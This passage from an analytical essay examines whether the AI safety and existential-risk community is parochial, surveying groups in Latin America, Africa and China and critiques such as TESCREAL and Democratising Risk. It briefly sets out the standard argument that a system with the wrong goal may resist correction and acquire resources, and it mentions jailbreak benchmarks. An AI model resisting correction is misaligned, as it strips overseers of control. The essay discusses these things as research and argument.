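| Latin America | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Of which low- and middle-income | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The EU is one of the Network's three European members, but the September column leaves out the European Commission. Twenty-four countries signed at least one of the two statements, and six of them are low- or middle-income.

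The United States, China and India signed neither statement, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. Support therefore did not divide between the West and the rest of the world, since the country with the largest AI companies stayed out while Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the September call. However, signing requires little of a government, particularly one with no frontier developers to regulate. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Paris text was too weak, and the text sets no shared limits on risk. Both statements also cover so much besides loss of control that a leader could sign with only cyberattacks in mind.

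### Latin America

There is much less evidence about local groups, and most of it comes from people who run them or know the organizers, so these accounts are best read as case reports.

The largest group in Latin America is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members and is based around the University of Buenos Aires. Its founders include Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo. It teaches introductory courses with BlueDot Impact, holds weekly workshops in which members rebuild the code behind recent safety papers, and runs a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Much of its work bears directly on catastrophic risk. Members have published on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, on using debates between AI systems to supervise them, and on testing whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In another project,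 members looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence.

Much of that research came out of hackathons, events in which teams produce a paper or a tool in a few days. The Brazilian researcher argues that weekend projects never grow into a research programme, and found no university laboratory in the region devoted to making advanced AI safe. Students who want to continue often have to leave, which is consistent with the emigration reported in the EA Survey.

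Two of Latin America's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, have closed. Both brought newcomers into the field. Brazilians founded Condor Camp, and the fellowship was based at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Two closures is a lot for a region whose oldest effort dates only from 2022, and a count of its groups at their peak would overstate what lasted. Smaller groups survive, including AI Safety Brazil, whose interests range from biased software to catastrophe.

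Safety research in the region also covers problems other than loss of control. A team connected with the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese, and found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. A broad count of safety papers should include this work because it is technical research on how models fail.

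### Africa

AI Safety Nigeria runs courses that introduce researchers, policymakers and practitioners to alignment, oversight failures and catastrophic risk. One of its organisers, based in Ibadan, says most participants had never come across these ideas and wanted to know why nobody had introduced them sooner. This account suggests that lack of exposure limits interest, although people who sign up for such a course are not a random sample of Nigerians. The organiser also works on language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English, and on AI for clinics with few resources.

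In an online essay, the organiser wrote that Africa's AI safety workers "can be counted on two hands" and mostly have other jobs as well. A reader replied with a list of further efforts. The organiser already knew of two, the ILINA Program and the African Hub on AI Safety, but had not heard of a third, a centre called CASA, and conceded that more was going on than outsiders could see. A funder in San Francisco could easily miss several such centres, given that someone leading this work in Nigeria had missed one.

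The ILINA Program, led by Cecil Abungu, is the closest of the three to the existential risk community's concerns, with research on Africa's role in the safety of frontier AI. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has more institutional support. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance lead it, with a multi-year grant from Canadian and British government bodies. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the hub focuses mainly on risks that fall hardest on marginalised groups, especially women and girls. In one of its main projects, it works with community organisations to catalogue the harms AI does to women. The hub also covers the reliability of AI systems and their protection from attack, but the report does not present extinction or loss of control as part of the hub's work.

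The Global Center on AI Governance alone has a team of 13, so a broad definition of safety would put the African total well above ten. If the definition covers only catastrophic risk, the organiser may have been roughly right that the total can be counted on two hands.

The Center also helped to found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of fifteen organisations that launched at India's AI summit in February 2026. Its members want the experience of communities affected by AI to shape safety standards, and they plan to gather evidence of harms and share it across regions. The group has more members than the governments' Network, and its existence is similarly weak evidence of concern about extinction. The group and the African Hub are too new for anyone to tell whether they will last.

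### Asia

Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that hosts discussions of AI safety in China and works on risks from frontier models. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit from a team led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Concordia connects established Chinese experts with their foreign counterparts, whereas the Buenos Aires hub and AI Safety Nigeria mostly train beginners.

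The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum runs, have an even narrower focus, with existential risk as their explicit subject. Yao is among the main conveners. The first meeting ended with a warning that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". By June 2025 the dialogues had produced three such statements, a longer record than many local groups have.

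The same few people appear in several of these Chinese efforts. Yao convenes the dialogues and is a leading figure in CnAISDA. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council, is also prominent in CnAISDA and signed two of the three statements. Yao and Xue were two of the co-authors on a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Counting each body or statement as separate evidence would make the Chinese part of the community look larger than it is. But these few people have access to government that a student group in Buenos Aires or Ibadan lacks.

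## Whether the concentration shows parochialism

Critics draw different conclusions from the community's concentration in a few rich places, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Some think the fear of AI catastrophe is a product of Silicon Valley and Oxford ideology. Others accept that catastrophe is worth studying but think such a narrow group will miss dangers and remedies that people elsewhere would notice. A third group objects that Western donors have the power to decide what counts as safety, and that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

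### Ideology and interests

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the best-known case that the fear is ideological. Torres used to be a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the effects of present actions on the far future. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their thesis that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as broadly capable as a person, has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. It also says that supporters of this drive use the language of safety "to evade accountability". The criticism applies equally to people who expect AI to bring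 utopia and those who expect it to kill everyone.

Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between Gebru and Torres, gives the argument in more detail. Torres traces transhumanism, the project of transcending human limits through technology, to early twentieth-century eugenicists. Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and added utilitarian ones a year later. Counting everyone who could live in a colonised universe, 10<sup>58</sup> people by one estimate, then makes the 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty seem negligible. Gebru adds that this outlook suits billionaires because it lets them try to save humanity without giving up their wealth or treating their workers better. She saw the founding of OpenAI as saviourism by a "really homogeneous group of people".

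Even if this history is right, it does not settle whether AI is dangerous. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) severely criticises the field but accepts that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". The forum post *red teaming existential risk from ai*, which is sceptical of the danger, also tells readers to ignore the pedigree of whoever makes the argument.

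*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual steps in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and acquires more resources, so a system with the wrong goal may resist correction. If it has also become far more capable than people, perhaps by improving itself, they may be unable to stop it. Any of these steps could be false, but none depends on eugenics or the value of people not yet born. The mathematician I. J. Good published the idea of a self-improving machine in 1965, whereas Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, though with older roots.

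Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that Gebru and Torres have noticed a real similarity between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay causes deaths. Both assume that human minds are not special and that the future will soon get very strange. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and people who expect dangerous AI within decades don't need to appeal to trillions of future lives to justify their worry. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, and that the philosophy "doesn’t really enter into it".

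That goes a little too far. Two people who agree that the chance of extinction is one in a thousand can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to reduce it, depending largely on how many future lives they count. Values also affect the definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition covers a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years but never make major technological progress. Most people would not call that a catastrophe. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres likewise objects that the standard definition is closely tied to the TESCREAL movements. The charge that these ideas reflect where they came from is a serious objection to that definition, but a very weak one to the narrower claim that AI could kill everyone or escape human control.

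The appeal to billionaires' interests is also weaker than it looks, because those interests could lead them to either promote or dismiss fears about AI. Gebru herself recalls that about a decade earlier many people in AI laughed at such fears, and companies with products to sell have an obvious reason to play them down. Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and, by Gebru's account, announced his own AI company the next day. This is a good reason to doubt his motives, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

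Origins do matter, though, when the evidence for a belief is that many clever people hold it. People who find the case for AI catastrophe persuasive tend to join the field and look for further arguments, while unpersuaded people usually work on something else, leaving their objections undeveloped. One member of the community who takes the risk seriously cited such selection effects as a reason to distrust estimates of it as high as 80% by 2070. Money may add to the problem. Cremer wrote that the two authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the dispute over whether to publish *Democratising Risk*, and that one point of contention was whether effective altruist funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. This doesn't show that any funder would have done so, but the fear alone could discourage criticism.

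A standard statistical formula shows how much shared influences can matter. Suppose *n* people estimate a risk equally reliably, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. For the roughly 1,100 people estimated to work full time on AI safety, a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective number to about ten, and doubling the size of the field would barely change that. Nobody has measured the correlation, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show why a headcount from one network is poor evidence. The same applies to sceptics who share an employer or a social circle.

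Some of the people who now agree that AI poses an existential risk came from outside the network. Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, did not belong to the TESCREAL movements, and Torres remembers that convincing them was a struggle. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. But conversation is an ordinary way for arguments to spread. An expert who accepted the idea after resisting it for years is better evidence for it than a recruit hired partly because he already agreed.

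### What a narrow group might miss

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote their critique as insiders, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They think the study of human extinction is vital but relies too much on what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise total well-being). Few people share this outlook. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism.

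They argue that the narrowness affects which risks get attention. Researchers who ask which single hazard could kill everyone will favour AI over climate change, because nobody can yet rule out the scenarios proposed for AI, whereas far more data limits what people can plausibly imagine about climate change. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in a book chapter also called *Democratising Risk*, would ask instead how much a process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, including by leaving societies less able to cope with the next shock. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it disabled infrastructure that many other systems depend on.

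Their example of a neglected remedy has held up less well. They complain that Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on safe AGI rather than moratoria, transparency measures or surveys of citizens. Since then, Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute have both called for a pause. Neither is a newcomer from the global majority, so the community corrected at least part of this omission without becoming much more diverse.

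Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) make a more directly geographic case in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They argue that the main AI risks in the Global South have less to do with Northern ideas of AI safety than with long-standing extraction, exclusion and marginalisation. In Kenya, cattle herders used an American-designed tool that repeatedly misdiagnosed malnutrition because its developers had trained it on heavier Western breeds. In India, a fraud-detection system removed 1.9 million people from the welfare rolls, and front-line officials trusted the software over claimants' documents. A later check of 200,000 of those people found that the system had wrongly removed about 15,000.

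None of these failures threatens human survival. But the Indian case also matters for loss of control, because it shows that officials can defer to a machine even when the people it has harmed bring proof that it is wrong. A researcher who has only seen AI tested in a laboratory might underestimate how easily that happens. Anthony and colleagues also say that many of the same harms affect marginalised people in Europe and North America, so an organisation could hire from more countries and still learn little about these harms.

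The usual reply is that all this is a reason to widen the field, not to abandon its subject. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which comes from within the field, argues that evidence about unprecedented catastrophes is so sparse that researchers should start from several sets of assumptions rather than rely on one. Another reply is that there is nothing wrong with specialisation, and that everyone may benefit if longtermists dominate one small field while other moral views dominate nearly everything else. That is persuasive for research, but less so once the specialists advise governments, as some already did when Cremer and Kemp were writing.

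Many AI safety workers outside the West want the field to be broader but do not think its central concern is mistaken. The Nigerian organiser describes AI safety as a Western conversation with very few exceptions, and points out that the annotators who teach AI systems which answers are good are mostly Western. As a result, the systems often misread mental distress and social norms in West Africa. The organiser also expects human oversight to erode fastest where regulators are weak, a possibility that researchers in Berkeley have less reason to notice.

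In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden AI takeover. As AI makes human participation less necessary, they argued, people would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. The Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin America's safety work thinks this resembles an older Latin American worry about dependency, in which countries that rely on foreign technology become locked into it and lose the power to make their own decisions. On this view, people who fear for national sovereignty and people who fear superintelligence may have the same worry on different timescales.

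Dependency resembles gradual disempowerment, but it moves power from some people to others, while gradual disempowerment could leave nobody in charge. The remedies can therefore conflict. A country might reduce its dependence on California by building its own powerful models, but this would not make those models controllable and would add another developer to the race. Latam-GPT, a language model coordinated from Chile, is mainly a project for sovereignty and representation, and the Brazilian researcher found no systematic safety evaluations of it. Still, the resemblance counts against the idea that loss of control makes sense only to people who share Silicon Valley's view of the future.

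### Attention and money

The complaint about displacement would stand even if the danger were real and the field diverse. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalls that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She sees such comparisons as a way to dismiss harms to workers, artists and marginalised groups while the same companies keep causing them. AlgorithmWatch is milder in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but says that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics.

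Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, break the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype, lets technology executives dominate policy and turns politicians' attention to the future. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. They find the causal evidence weak. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in AI investment than fear of extinction, and that extra investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society.

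Experimental evidence also counts against the simplest version of the argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. But people can care about both at once, whereas a foundation has a fixed budget and a minister has limited time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether talk of extinction displaces other work in institutions.

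An essay posted in May 2026 makes the complaint about money on behalf of people trying to enter the field. Its author expects a large increase in AI safety funding and fears that most of it will go to organisations that already have money. The author argues that grantmakers look for publications, institutional posts and mutual acquaintances, and so overlook people in Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta or São Paulo who draft policies and run courses without a salary. The author estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and wants them to judge the work itself and send scouts to regions they don't know. The essay gives no figures for rejected applicants, so it cannot show that grantmakers turn away good proposals. But even without deliberate exclusion, a small number of evaluators with similar backgrounds would produce much the same pattern.

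Some of the concentration has a practical justification. Donors who hope to influence a few companies and governments have good reason to fund work near them, just as GovAI had good reason to expand in Washington. This reason applies more to model testing in San Francisco or policy advice in London than to introductory courses and theoretical research, which people can do almost anywhere.

As for displacement, Brennan notes that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy take a "portfolio" approach, funding both charities that help people now and work on the long-term future. AI safety accounted for well under half of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. This rebuts the charge that its donors care only about the future, but not the charge that they have too much say over which AI harms count.

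Researchers in poorer countries have their own reasons for refusing to choose between present harms and catastrophe. The Nigerian organiser argues that advanced AI will reach Africa before its institutions are ready, and that diplomats, with little technical help from African specialists, are already negotiating rules that could last for decades. The Brazilian researcher points out that models' safeguards often work worse in Portuguese, Spanish and Indigenous languages, which gives attackers an easy way to find weaknesses they can use elsewhere. Poorly protected health and biological databases could also help someone cause a pandemic that would spread beyond Latin America. On these accounts, a poor country can be badly exposed to catastrophe even if it built none of the systems responsible.

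Dependence on foreign donors still has drawbacks. The Brazilian researcher says that local institutions are wary of appearing to serve an American agenda. The funding is also fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of a major effective altruist donor, the movement had to cancel outreach across the region.

### How independent the agreement is

The new groups outside the West are stronger evidence against parochialism if their members became concerned independently of the older network. If they share that network's donors and learned the arguments from its courses, their agreement partly reflects its influence. The Buenos Aires hub teaches its introductory courses with London's BlueDot Impact, and the Nigerian organiser says the field's canonical texts come from Oxford and Berkeley.

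Such groups show that the arguments can persuade people with very different lives. It would be surprising for the Nigerian courses to attract interest if the ideas appealed only to rich Californians. But being persuaded by an argument is different from arriving at it independently. In the earlier illustration, where about 1,100 connected people count as much as ten independent ones, ten more people who had reached the same estimate independently would roughly double the weight of the evidence.

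The best candidates come from China. Besides the early worries among scientists and the 2021 norms on human control, Singer and colleagues report that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work in 2019 on AI principles that called for AI to be secure and controllable. All this came before the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, so neither can have started it. Chinese scientists have since published surveys of alignment methods and SALAD-Bench, a test that covers whether AI models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

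The separation is far from complete. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Chinese scientists read foreign research. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists expressed enthusiasm for a national safety institute in response to comments from Tegmark. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, but the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. "Controllable" can also mean several things in China, where regulators' immediate priority in the early 2020s was to keep generated content politically acceptable.

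Chinese concern is therefore stronger evidence against parochialism than another course that teaches the Western curriculum, but weaker than concern that had arisen wholly independently. Work that Chinese institutions chose and paid for themselves is stronger evidence than joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose organiser has received money from Open Philanthropy.

### Opinion across countries

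Polls could provide a broader test, since most respondents have never met an AI safety researcher, but they would need to measure more than general unease about AI. Anthony and colleagues cite the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2021 World Risk Poll, in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. This suggests that unease about AI is not limited to the rich, but people can distrust a system because it might cheat them, watch them or take their job. Anthony and colleagues connect the result with the exclusion of poorer countries from decisions about AI, not with fear of extinction.

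For a useful comparison, researchers would need to ask people in every country the same question, using the words "human extinction" or "permanent loss of control". Even small differences in definition matter. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although existential catastrophe is the broader term. They add that the public's answers to survey questions about extinction depend heavily on how the questions are framed.

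*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 international experts. In a Delphi study, participants usually see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. This is a sensible way to pool knowledge, but it makes their final answers less independent. Ranking priorities also doesn't show how likely experts think extinction is, because someone can think a catastrophe quite possible and still put a more immediate problem first.
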